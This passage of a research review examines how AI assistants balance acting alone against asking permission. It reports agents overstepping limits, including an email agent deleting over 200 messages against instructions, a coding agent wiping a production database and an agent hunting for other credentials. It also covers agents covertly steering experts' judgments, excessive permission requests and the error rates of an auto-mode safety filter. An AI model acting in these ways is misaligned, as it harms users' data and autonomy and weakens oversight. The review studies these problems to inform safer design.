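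The group with rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. After statistical adjustment, these gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points, but the smaller gap was not reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

The rules did little because most postponed the decision. The 35 people in this group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

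| Action beyond the job | Approved by people who decided every action | Approved by people with an AI reviewer | Approved by people with their own rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
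| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column overstates the contrast because it leaves out people who had already chosen "never" or "allow". But even if we count every action in the rules group, 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Yan's experiment can't show why, but people who had written rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed some check.

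It is also unclear how many of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the job didn't call for it, but an assistant that asks first and gets a yes has permission. Someone who agrees to $12 of insurance may want it, and few people would object to a call to the airport. The result is strong evidence that an "ask" rule doesn't set a boundary in advance, but weaker evidence that people failed to protect themselves.

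Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was too small. Among the 94 participants who remained from the random stage, the gap between rules and approving everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The experiment also used just seven overreaching actions in one scripted day and involved no real money or messages.

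### Why people choose "ask"

The four categories were broad, and a sensible person might want different answers for different actions in the same category. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples of each kind of action. For spending, one was a small fee needed to finish a job and the other was an optional extra that nobody had requested. In the rules group, people gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. Someone who would allow the fee but not the extra could express that only by choosing "ask".

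Broad categories don't explain everything, though. In 22 cases people had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they chose the matching rule in only half of these cases. Both actions involving private information went beyond the job, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the job. Yet only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what the assistant would try to read, and "ask" let them still allow or refuse it.

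The rules cut the number of questions from 18 to about 11 per person, but once Yan included the time people spent writing the rules, the total time saved was too small to be statistically reliable. The rules would probably save more time over many days, since people write them only once.

### Liking an item and letting an assistant buy it

A person's choices can reveal distinctions that four broad rules can't express. In their shopping experiment, Shimizu and colleagues separated liking an item from permitting its purchase. They also tested whether a statistical model could learn from one person's answers where she draws the line.

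They wrote 270 cases about clothes and hotels. Each started from a shopper with a known concern, such as shoes that pinch, and a product that suited her. The researchers then changed one or more details and kept the product the same. Apart from how well the item matched her taste, they varied four factors:

- **Evidence:** whether the product information settles her concern, says nothing about it or contradicts itself.
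- **Reversibility:** whether she can return the item or cancel the room.
- **Price:** how the cost compares with her own limit, and whether a suspiciously low price has an explanation.
- **Urgency:** whether the item is about to sell out.

One participant judged all 270 cases and the other fourteen judged 60 each, choosing between buying automatically, asking first and not buying. They allowed an automatic purchase in 41% of judgments (26 of 63) in the most favourable case, and in 29% when the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste. Taste therefore affected permission, but less than we might expect if permission depended only on liking the item.

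People disagreed a great deal, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed most about items they couldn't return, where nearly everyone wanted the agent to ask first, and least about prices and poor matches. An assistant that drew the line where the average person does would therefore misjudge many people's preferences.

### Predicting one person's line

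Shimizu and colleagues used logistic regression to learn where each person draws the line. This standard method estimates how much weight each factor carries in a person's answers. They fitted it to some of each person's judgments and tested it on the rest. For the typical participant, it correctly predicted which of the three answers they gave about 72% of the time. When trained on everyone else's answers instead, it was right between 30% and 68% of the time, depending on the person.

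Predicting only whether a person would allow an automatic purchase was easier. After 30 to 40 of that person's own judgments, the median accuracy was 79%, with a range of 61% to 93%. Always guessing each person's more common answer would have been right 68% of the time on average. An unwanted purchase is also a more serious error than a missed one, and more than a third of the purchases that the best versions of the model would have made automatically were ones the person had not allowed.

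The personal model still predicted where people drew the line better than a simple setting for boldness did. Shimizu and colleagues tried 80 combinations of AI model and standing instruction, and none did as well. A bolder instruction makes an assistant buy more often, but it doesn't account for one shopper worrying about returns and another about unknown sellers.

The model could not use what it learned about clothes to predict judgments about hotels, or the reverse. Its accuracy was between 83% and 91% when it was tested on the kind of purchase it had learned from, but 31% or 32% on the other kind, about the same as picking one of the three answers at random. This result comes from a single participant, a member of the research team, because nobody else judged enough cases of both kinds. But the group's answers also suggest that people draw the line in different places for hotels and clothes,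 since they allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel judgments and 25% of clothing judgments. If that holds for real shoppers, the traveller's assistant would have to learn separately where she draws the line for flights, gifts and messages.

Thirty to forty judgments is also a lot to ask of anybody. If each question causes the traveller $1.50 worth of trouble, as in the earlier example, she would put up with $45 to $60 worth before the assistant learned where she draws the line for one kind of purchase. Learning from approvals she gives anyway would be less trouble for her, as long as she reads what she approves.

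### Giving a model someone's personal policy

Shimizu and colleagues then turned each person's learned line into a short written policy, with entries such as "confirm first when the item can't be returned". They gave these policies to sixteen AI models and counted how often each model bought something the person had not allowed it to buy automatically.

| Model | Overreach without the policy | Overreach with the policy |
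|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 37% |
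| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 87% | 48% |

Every model improved, but the best still overreached in about one in nine of these cases. The policies also made the models too cautious in places. The share of purchases that people would have allowed but the models did not make rose from 15% to 36%. Shimizu and colleagues derived each policy from the same cases they used in the test, so the figures show how well models follow a policy that fits those cases, not how well a learned policy would work on new purchases.

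The largest doubt is that the participants were playing a role, so their answers may not match what they would allow with their own bank accounts. The low agreement could also come from confusing cases or careless answers rather than real differences between people. Shimizu and colleagues reply that they could predict a person's answers from that person's other answers, which would not be possible if the answers were random. This is a good argument against pure noise, but it doesn't show that a person's line is stable, because nobody judged the same cases again a week later.

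### Saying what you want or showing it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used lotteries to test whether an AI learns more about what people want from their instructions or from their choices. The 267 participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a participant's choices, and another was given only her instructions. Both then predicted what she would choose from 13 new pairs.

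The copy that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy that saw the instructions was right 71% of the time. Both gains look small, since Claude was right 65% of the time with no information about the person. But two choices were enough to predict as well as the written instructions did, provided they came from harder pairs and not from ones where nearly everybody would choose the same lottery.

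The problem seems to be how people write their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a participant's 13 choices, a copy of Claude that followed them predicted correctly 73% of the time. Participants' own instructions were much shorter, and the more closely they resembled Claude's, the closer the resulting predictions were to those based on choices. Ellis and Huang give a similar example, in which someone asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a very long layover, which she never thought to rule out.

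Choices gave the better predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People couldn't tell which worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two copies to choose for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably more than chance. An assistant that asks the traveller to choose between "learn from what I do" and "follow what I tell you" may therefore get a poor answer.

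These predictions cover which lottery a person would pick, but not whether she would want an AI to pick it for her. To learn whether she would, the assistant needs evidence of how much control she wants, such as which purchases she approved without checking and which she insisted on making herself.

### Drafting rules for people to approve

An assistant could combine the two sources by drafting a rule from someone's choices and asking her to confirm it. Yan suggests this as a way to avoid endless "ask" rules. If a person keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the assistant could offer to send those without asking, while still asking about messages to anyone new. The traveller might see: "You've approved the last six train tickets under $40. Should I book these myself from now on?"

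Such a rule would be narrower than "allow spending", and she could read it, unlike a set of statistical weights. It would also give the assistant permission rather than a prediction of what she would allow. The experiments with lotteries and policies make the idea plausible, since a model wrote useful instructions from people's choices and other models partly followed policies derived from people's judgments. But no participant in either experiment checked the drafts. People who approve actions without much thought may approve rules the same way, and carelessly approving a rule does more damage because the rule covers every later case.

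### Starting with no history

A new assistant has no past choices to learn from, so it could start by assuming that the traveller is like other people. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with decisions about personal data, such as whether an agent may give a travel company someone's date of birth. They asked 205 people about many imaginary situations and built a system that predicted each person's answers from their own earlier answers and those of people who had answered similarly.

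With no history for a person, the system's predictions were right 66.9% of the time. Adding that person's answers in one to four situations improved its accuracy by 10.8%, and with more history it reached 85.1%. When it predicted only the cases where its confidence was high, it was right 94.4% of the time, so an assistant could decide those cases itself and ask the person about the rest.

Other people's answers were more useful here than in the shopping study. One reason may be that Wu, Yang and colleagues drew on many more people and looked for similar ones, while Shimizu and colleagues combined everyone else's answers. People may also agree more about data than about purchases, since few would refuse to give an airline their name.

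The assistant could also ask about things it will need later. Most methods for choosing questions count only the benefit to the current task, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, show what this misses. Suppose that knowing whether the traveller minds changing planes would save her an average of $0.50 per trip, while the question costs her $1.50. An assistant that thinks about one trip at a time will never ask, however often she travels. If she takes four trips, the answer is worth $2.00, and asking once pays off. In general, when an answer saves the same amount each time:

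*ask when (number of later uses) × (average saving per use) > cost of asking*

Wang and colleagues tested a method based on this idea on simulated users with up to 20 future tasks each. About a third of the preferences worth asking about (34.4%) were worth it only because the answers could be used repeatedly. Their method learned 80.3% of these, compared with 5.1% for a method that considered one task at a time. But an ideal planner with knowledge of the future learned only 44.9%, so their method probably asked about too many. Asking about everything was worse than asking nothing, because the burden of the questions outweighed the value of the answers.

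The ideal planner also never needed to ask about one of these preferences before the first task that used it. So the traveller's assistant can wait until she books a flight to ask about seats, instead of starting with a questionnaire.

Current assistants rarely ask such questions. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users 284 unspoken rules, such as avoiding crowded events. Agents could learn these rules by asking questions while helping with everyday tasks. Later, each agent had to act alone on a task where one of the rules mattered. Eight models acted correctly in 15 to 24% of these tasks, compared with 83 to 97% when the researchers told them the relevant rule.

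The scores are low partly because Wu, Zou and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent would usually get wrong without the rule. The agents' questions are more revealing. Seven of the eight models followed an instruction to ask one question of this kind per session, but at most about one question in ten uncovered a rule, because the agents were poor at choosing what to ask. Asking more questions would also have risks, since Wu, Zou and colleagues warn that agents trained to ask ahead could become intrusive and collect more personal information than people expect.

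Nearly all of the hidden rules were about what to do, and only two of the 284 called for confirmation. Questions about control may be easier to think of. Everyone who uses an assistant to book travel has to decide whether it may pay without asking, so the assistant could ask about this the first time a payment comes up.

### Learning from corrections

When the traveller tells the assistant that it should have shown her a message first, the assistant learns more than it would from a refusal. She identifies an action, says what was wrong with it and often implies what to do next time. As with a refusal, the assistant still has to work out whether the correction applies to all messages, only those to her family, or only those about the wedding.

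An assistant can store a correction and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that programmers had given to coding agents and tested whether six models would follow them in later tasks. With no record of the corrections, the models behaved as the programmers wanted in 31.6% of checks. Mem0, a popular memory program, raised this to 42.5%. Giving the models all the corrections as plain rules raised it to 55.0%, and giving them only the relevant rules worked no better. Some models repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task.

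The models did best, at 70.1%, when each rule stated where it applied and a separate check tested whether they had followed it. Zhou and colleagues built a system, TellOnce, that creates such rules automatically:

1. It looks for a correction in what the user has written and decides whether it should last beyond the current task.
2. It identifies what the user wants, where the rule applies and what exceptions it has. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, it doesn't activate the rule.
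3. It compares the rule with existing ones and revises, replaces or adds as needed. It deletes a rule only if the user explicitly takes it back.
4. Where possible, it writes a check and tries it on examples of obeying the rule, breaking it and the rule not applying.
5. In later tasks, it shows the agent the relevant rules and runs the checks. If it lacks the evidence to tell whether the agent obeyed, it records "unknown" and doesn't count this as obedience.

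On travel-planning tasks with simulated users, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol violated the users' preferences in 56% of checks without a memory and in 13% with TellOnce. On harder tasks, TellOnce reduced the rate from 100% to 39%, so the traveller might still have to repeat herself.

The timing of a correction may also be informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) deals with people who correct robots. What people tolerated just before they stepped in helped predict when they would step in again, while what they did afterwards helped reveal their goal. A personal assistant could use a similar distinction. If the traveller stops it as soon as it opens a gift shop's website, she probably wants to choose the gift herself. If she lets it search and objects only when it picks a vase, she may just dislike the vase. An assistant that treats both objections as facts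 about her taste will keep choosing gifts even when she wants to choose them herself.

### Remembering how someone likes to be helped

Memory systems mostly store facts about a person's life and are much worse at storing how that person wants an assistant to behave. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for such preferences with four simulated users based on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each user had 14 preferences about matters such as when the agent should act alone and how it should ask for information, and some of these differed between work and personal life. The users never stated their preferences as settings, so the agent had to infer them from the users' reactions over 99 sessions.

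Agents with no memory picked the right behaviour 49.6% of the time, barely better than the 45.2% expected by chance. Three systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better than no memory. A simpler system, which keeps a running file of notes and shows the agent all of it, reached 59.2%.

The search systems failed because they looked for passages about the same subject as the current request. When the traveller asks for help with a dinner reservation, a search system might find her last three dinners but miss her complaint, made while booking a train, that the assistant asks too many questions. Li, Chen and colleagues checked what information the agents had when they made their decisions. It included a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases with the search systems and in 60 of 111 with the file of notes.

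A different weakness of the file was that agents applied preferences from one part of a user's life to another. When a user wanted different treatment at work and at home, agents with the file got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. An assistant that someone lets reschedule her meetings freely might also move lunch with her mother. This resembles the failed transfer from clothes to hotels, except that here the assistant applied what it had learned too widely without detecting the error.

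The study had only four users, all fictional, so the exact percentages mean little. But the agents chose correctly almost every time when the researchers told them the relevant preference. This suggests a short, visible list of standing rules, sorted by area of life, would currently be more reliable than leaving an assistant to search its memories.

### When people change their minds

People also sometimes approve actions they had earlier ruled out. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should ever do things like read their private messages. In the rules group, the assistant later asked permission for 56 actions of a kind that the person had answered "never" to, and people approved 24 of them. About half the group approved at least one.

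A person who gives such an approval may have changed her mind, made an exception, or clicked without reading. A change of mind should replace the old rule, an exception should leave it in place, and a careless click should count for nothing. The safest course is to carry out the approved action and keep the rule until she says otherwise. TellOnce also keeps rules until someone takes them back. Old rules pile up this way, so the assistant should occasionally ask whether one still applies.

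Different models may resolve such conflicts differently. Ellis and Huang looked at cases where a person's instructions pointed to one lottery and her past choices to the other. Given both sources, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49%. A traveller who switches to a new assistant could therefore find that her line has moved, even if she brings her rules and history along.

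Assistants are also slow to notice real changes in a person's preferences. Each simulated user in the study by Li, Chen and colleagues changed five preferences after something went wrong, such as the agent sending a message too early. Agents with the file of notes behaved correctly both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents with no memory.

### When silence looks like consent

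Li, Chen and colleagues mention that people reveal their preferences partly through the shortcuts they tolerate. If an assistant books a hotel without asking and the traveller says nothing, her silence suggests that she didn't mind, but she may not have noticed, may not have thought it worth a complaint, or may have meant to say something and forgotten.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little her silence proves. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants to choose hotels herself. If she does, she complains about 30% of the bookings it makes without asking, and if she doesn't, she never complains. One complaint would settle the question, but one booking without a complaint lowers the probability only to 41%, and three lower it only to 26%. These figures also assume that each silence is separate evidence. If she never complains to software, the assistant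 would learn no more from a hundred silent bookings than from one.

The error can also reinforce itself. An assistant that takes silence for consent asks less often, so the traveller has fewer chances to say no, and the assistant treats each booking she doesn't complain about as more evidence of consent. It can't use her approval rate to correct the mistake, because it no longer asks for approval.

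The same difficulty affects one of Yan's proposals, a short countdown after which a reversible action goes ahead unless the person cancels it. A countdown spares people a question and works well if they are looking at the screen, but the assistant can't tell whether someone watched it and agreed or was away from the screen. The assistant could go ahead with that one action when the countdown ends but still record her preference as unknown, just as TellOnce does when it has no evidence that an agent obeyed a rule. Before booking hotels routinely, it would ask her once, in plain words, whether she wanted it to.

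## What goes wrong when an assistant decides too much or asks too much?

When an assistant decides too much, the result can be as obvious as a deleted database or so subtle that the person believes she made the choice herself. An unnecessary question usually takes only a few seconds to answer, but an assistant can ask many of them a day, and they make people worse at noticing when it decides too much.

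### Deleting what nobody wanted deleted

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

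In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Her real inbox was too large for the safeguards that had worked in the test. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects". When a session grows too long for a model to handle, the agent replaces the older parts with a summary, which may leave out an instruction to wait. Yue had asked for an assistant that proposes and waits, but her main safeguard was an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still delete her mail.

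A second case happened too fast for anyone to intervene. PocketOS, an American company, provides software to rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command to its hosting provider. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted over 30 hours and that the company eventually recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task.

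Experienced users of Claude Code tend to stop approving each action and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. Interrupting works when a program spends twenty minutes writing code, but it would not have saved a database that disappeared in nine seconds.

Anthropic separates two causes of such accidents. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared file as its own. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step that the user would have refused. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and started searching settings files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. The traveller's assistant would make the same error if the hotel declined her card and the assistant found her partner's card number in an old email and paid with that.

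These stories don't show how often agents do serious damage, because people rarely write about the times when nothing went wrong. In the usage records described earlier, only 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible. But an agent can take hundreds of actions in a day, so a small risk per action may still matter.

### Decisions that people don't notice losing

Yue found out that her emails had gone, but an assistant can also settle a decision while the person believes she is making it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), experts who work with agents usually assume that the agent does the calculations and they make the judgments. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

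Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code studying a fictional farming cooperative, which offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. This involved five decisions, each with two defensible answers:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
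| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare results after adjusting for differences between farms | Compare how much farms changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

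For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make an honest case for its side and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

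The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But its leans on the four technical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but an agent can influence the recommendation through technical decisions without arguing for it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, and a different measure or set of farms could move the estimate above or below that target.

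Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence. The trial also makes it harder to interpret the finding that Claude Code's users make about 70% of the planning decisions, because some of those users may have been choosing what Claude had just argued for.

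Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts found its arguments convincing or just went along. Being convinced by good arguments is how advice is supposed to work, but either way, a coin flip largely determined the analysis. If thousands of analysts use a model with the same lean, they could all reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

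The trial was small, and nobody's farm depended on the answer. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). These weaknesses probably don't explain the effect on the four technical decisions, which is very large.

Working without the agent would have drawbacks too. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The report adds that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected analysts from the agent's influence.

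Asking for confirmation doesn't prevent this kind of error. Suppose the traveller is torn between a quiet hotel and the guesthouse where her cousins are staying. Her assistant mentions noise at the guesthouse three times and then asks which she would like. She picks the hotel and tells her cousins that she needed the sleep. Although she had the final say, the assistant's repeated mention of noise may have determined her choice.

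### A worse deal that feels fair

People may also not notice when a decision they delegated goes badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they might sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the other agents for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of this market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

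Participants then rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's set of deals and 11 preferred Haiku's. Some of those 11 may have liked the items better, since the agents didn't always trade the same things. But a person who sees only one price can't know that another agent would have got a better one.

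An assistant that learns from complaints has the same difficulty. If it pays $240 for a flight that a better assistant would have found for $210, the traveller won't complain, and neither of them will learn that a lower fare was available.

One agent made a mistake that was easier to spot when it bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. He had agreed to let the agent trade without consulting him, so it hadn't acted without permission, but one well-chosen question would have prevented the error.

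### Skill, authorship and judgment

Delegating can make it harder to judge the result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the problem into parts and check the agent's work. But participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may already have been weaker at data science.

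People who stop practising a skill may also lose it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and some feared that their technical skills would fade, though this doesn't show that they had. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

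That trial measured how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show that they forget what they already know. Some skills also aren't worth worrying about losing. A traveller may be happy never to learn how to compare baggage fees. The programmers have more reason for concern, because they need the skill to notice when an agent gets something wrong.

In personal matters, people risk adopting words or judgments that aren't their own. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for this in about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could distort someone's beliefs, lead her to adopt values that aren't her own, or push her to act against her values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some of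 them, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

Users rated potentially disempowering conversations higher than others, so ratings are a poor warning sign, as they were in Project Deal. The researchers couldn't establish how many people were harmed, because they didn't see what happened after the conversations. They also counted many conversations in which nobody delegated a decision, such as those where Claude endorsed a user's false beliefs.

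Feeling that a decision was one's own seems to be a poor guide to who made it. Most of the analysts felt that the recommendation was their own, even though a coin flip had shaped the analysis behind it. Someone who sends a message that an assistant wrote has decided to send it, but she may later feel that it didn't sound like her. If the traveller wants her family to hear from her, she needs to contribute something to the message before she approves it.

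### When people stop reading the questions

An assistant can try to avoid these problems by asking about everything, as Claude Code nearly does by default. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A careful user would accept 93% of requests if 93% of them were sensible, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. The evidence for fatigue comes mainly from what people report. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, for example, a third of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests. A high acceptance rate can still lead to fatigue, because someone who found nothing wrong with the last thirty requests has little reason to study the next one.

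A request protects someone only if she reads it, recognises the problem and refuses:

*share of harmful actions stopped = share of requests read × share of problems recognised*

Suppose the traveller's assistant asks for approval 100 times while planning the trip, and one request would cancel her parents' room by mistake. If she reads one request in five and would recognise the problem 90% of the time, she has an 18% chance of stopping it. If she approves every request without reading it, she has no chance of stopping the mistake and still has to respond 100 times.

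Approving a request without reading it can leave her worse off than not being asked. The assistant then has a record of her consent, which it may use to justify similar actions later. Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted by Ahmed, uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies that blame an algorithm for what went wrong. A company can also blame a customer who approved an action without reading the request.

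### Waiting, annoyance and giving up

Questions also take time for both the person and the agent, which often can't continue until it gets an answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Some of those agents were presumably waiting for decisions that people wanted to make, so the figure doesn't measure over-asking alone. But it suggests how the burden grows when one person runs several agents. If ten agents each ask three questions an hour, they interrupt that person every two minutes on average.

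How much an assistant annoys people depends partly on when it interrupts them. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with their work. They accepted help in 97.8% of cases when the agent prepared it while they were away, even though it contained errors they expected to spend about 20 minutes fixing. Even when immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and put no deadline at risk, 64.4% of responses favoured having it later.

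Some users who tire of permission requests turn them all off. The Claude Code setting that does this has "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations but lists it as one of two ways that users escape approval fatigue. Someone who chooses it to avoid questions about harmless files will also get no question before the agent deletes something important. It is harder to tell how many people stop using the assistant altogether, because usage records mostly cover those who stayed.

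### Which error people mind more

Oh and colleagues also asked whether people would accept worse work from an assistant that respected their wishes about control. In one scenario, an agent books short revision sessions for a language class, and the user has insisted on approving each booking. One version of the agent gets every detail right but books without asking, while the other asks first but leaves one translation out of the notes. In 68.3% of comparisons across scenarios like this, participants preferred the agent that asked.

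In other scenarios, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. Participants chose between an agent that did so but missed a detail and one that got everything right but asked for needless approval. They chose the agent that went ahead only 15.0% of the time. Participants therefore minded overreach most, then small mistakes, then needless questions.

In both kinds of scenario, participants may have preferred the agent that left less to fix, so this difference may be less about control than it appears. A person can correct an incomplete booking before approving it, but has to repair one that the agent has already made. The comparison also involved only one needless question, so it can't show how people would feel after many. Participants also only imagined being the user and had no calendar of their own at risk.

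Both errors damage trust when an assistant repeats them. Participants read logs of an imaginary week in which the agent's results were always correct, and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent started ignoring the user's wishes about control after following them, and rose by 1.27 when an agent started following them after ignoring them. One agent behaved well, then badly, then well again. Participants considered its last action appropriate (4.71 out of 5), but their trust, which had started at 4.43, recovered only to 3.43.

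Participants judged agents by what the user in the story had asked for, not by what they themselves would have wanted. When the two agents' work was equally good, participants chose the agent that followed the user's wishes in 85.7% of cases where they shared those wishes and 90.6% of cases where they didn't.

Current agents often misjudge how much control a user wants. Oh and colleagues tested nine models with simulated users, and the best, Claude Opus 5, acted at the level of control the user wanted in 52.4% of cases. The agents did better with users who wanted to review their work than with users who wanted them to proceed on their own, so asking too much may be a more common mistake than overreaching, at least in this test. When AI models rated the agents' trustworthiness, the ratings mostly didn't reflect these mistakes. A developer who relies on such ratings could unknowingly release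 an assistant that annoys its users.

### Why reducing one error increases the other

An assistant that asks more readily catches more overreach but also raises more false alarms. Anthropic measured this trade-off while building auto mode, in which a second AI model checks Claude's riskier actions in place of the user. A fast filter, set to block anything doubtful, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. When the model then checked the flagged actions more carefully, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overreaching ones. Both miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 examples.

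Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and overreaches in ten of them. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the two error rates would mean for a person who had to review every flagged action.

| | Fast filter only | Fast filter and careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 | 40 |
| Overreaching actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Overreaching actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Flagged actions that are overreach | About 1 in 92 | About 1 in 6 |

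The fast filter alone catches one more overreaching action but leads to about 800 more questions. At $1.50 each, those questions cost about $1,200. That would be well worth paying to save a company's database, but far too much to prevent a few wrong hotel bookings.

The calculation also assumes that the person reads every question, which is unlikely when only one in 92 matters. Suppose she would catch 90% of the problems among the 48 questions from the careful check, or about 7.5 overreaching actions. If her attention dropped and she caught less than 80% of the problems among the 858 questions from the fast filter, the filter would stop fewer overreaching actions than the careful check, despite asking more often. Past some point, an assistant that asks more questions makes more unnecessary interruptions and also takes more overreaching actions.

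### Ways to reduce both errors

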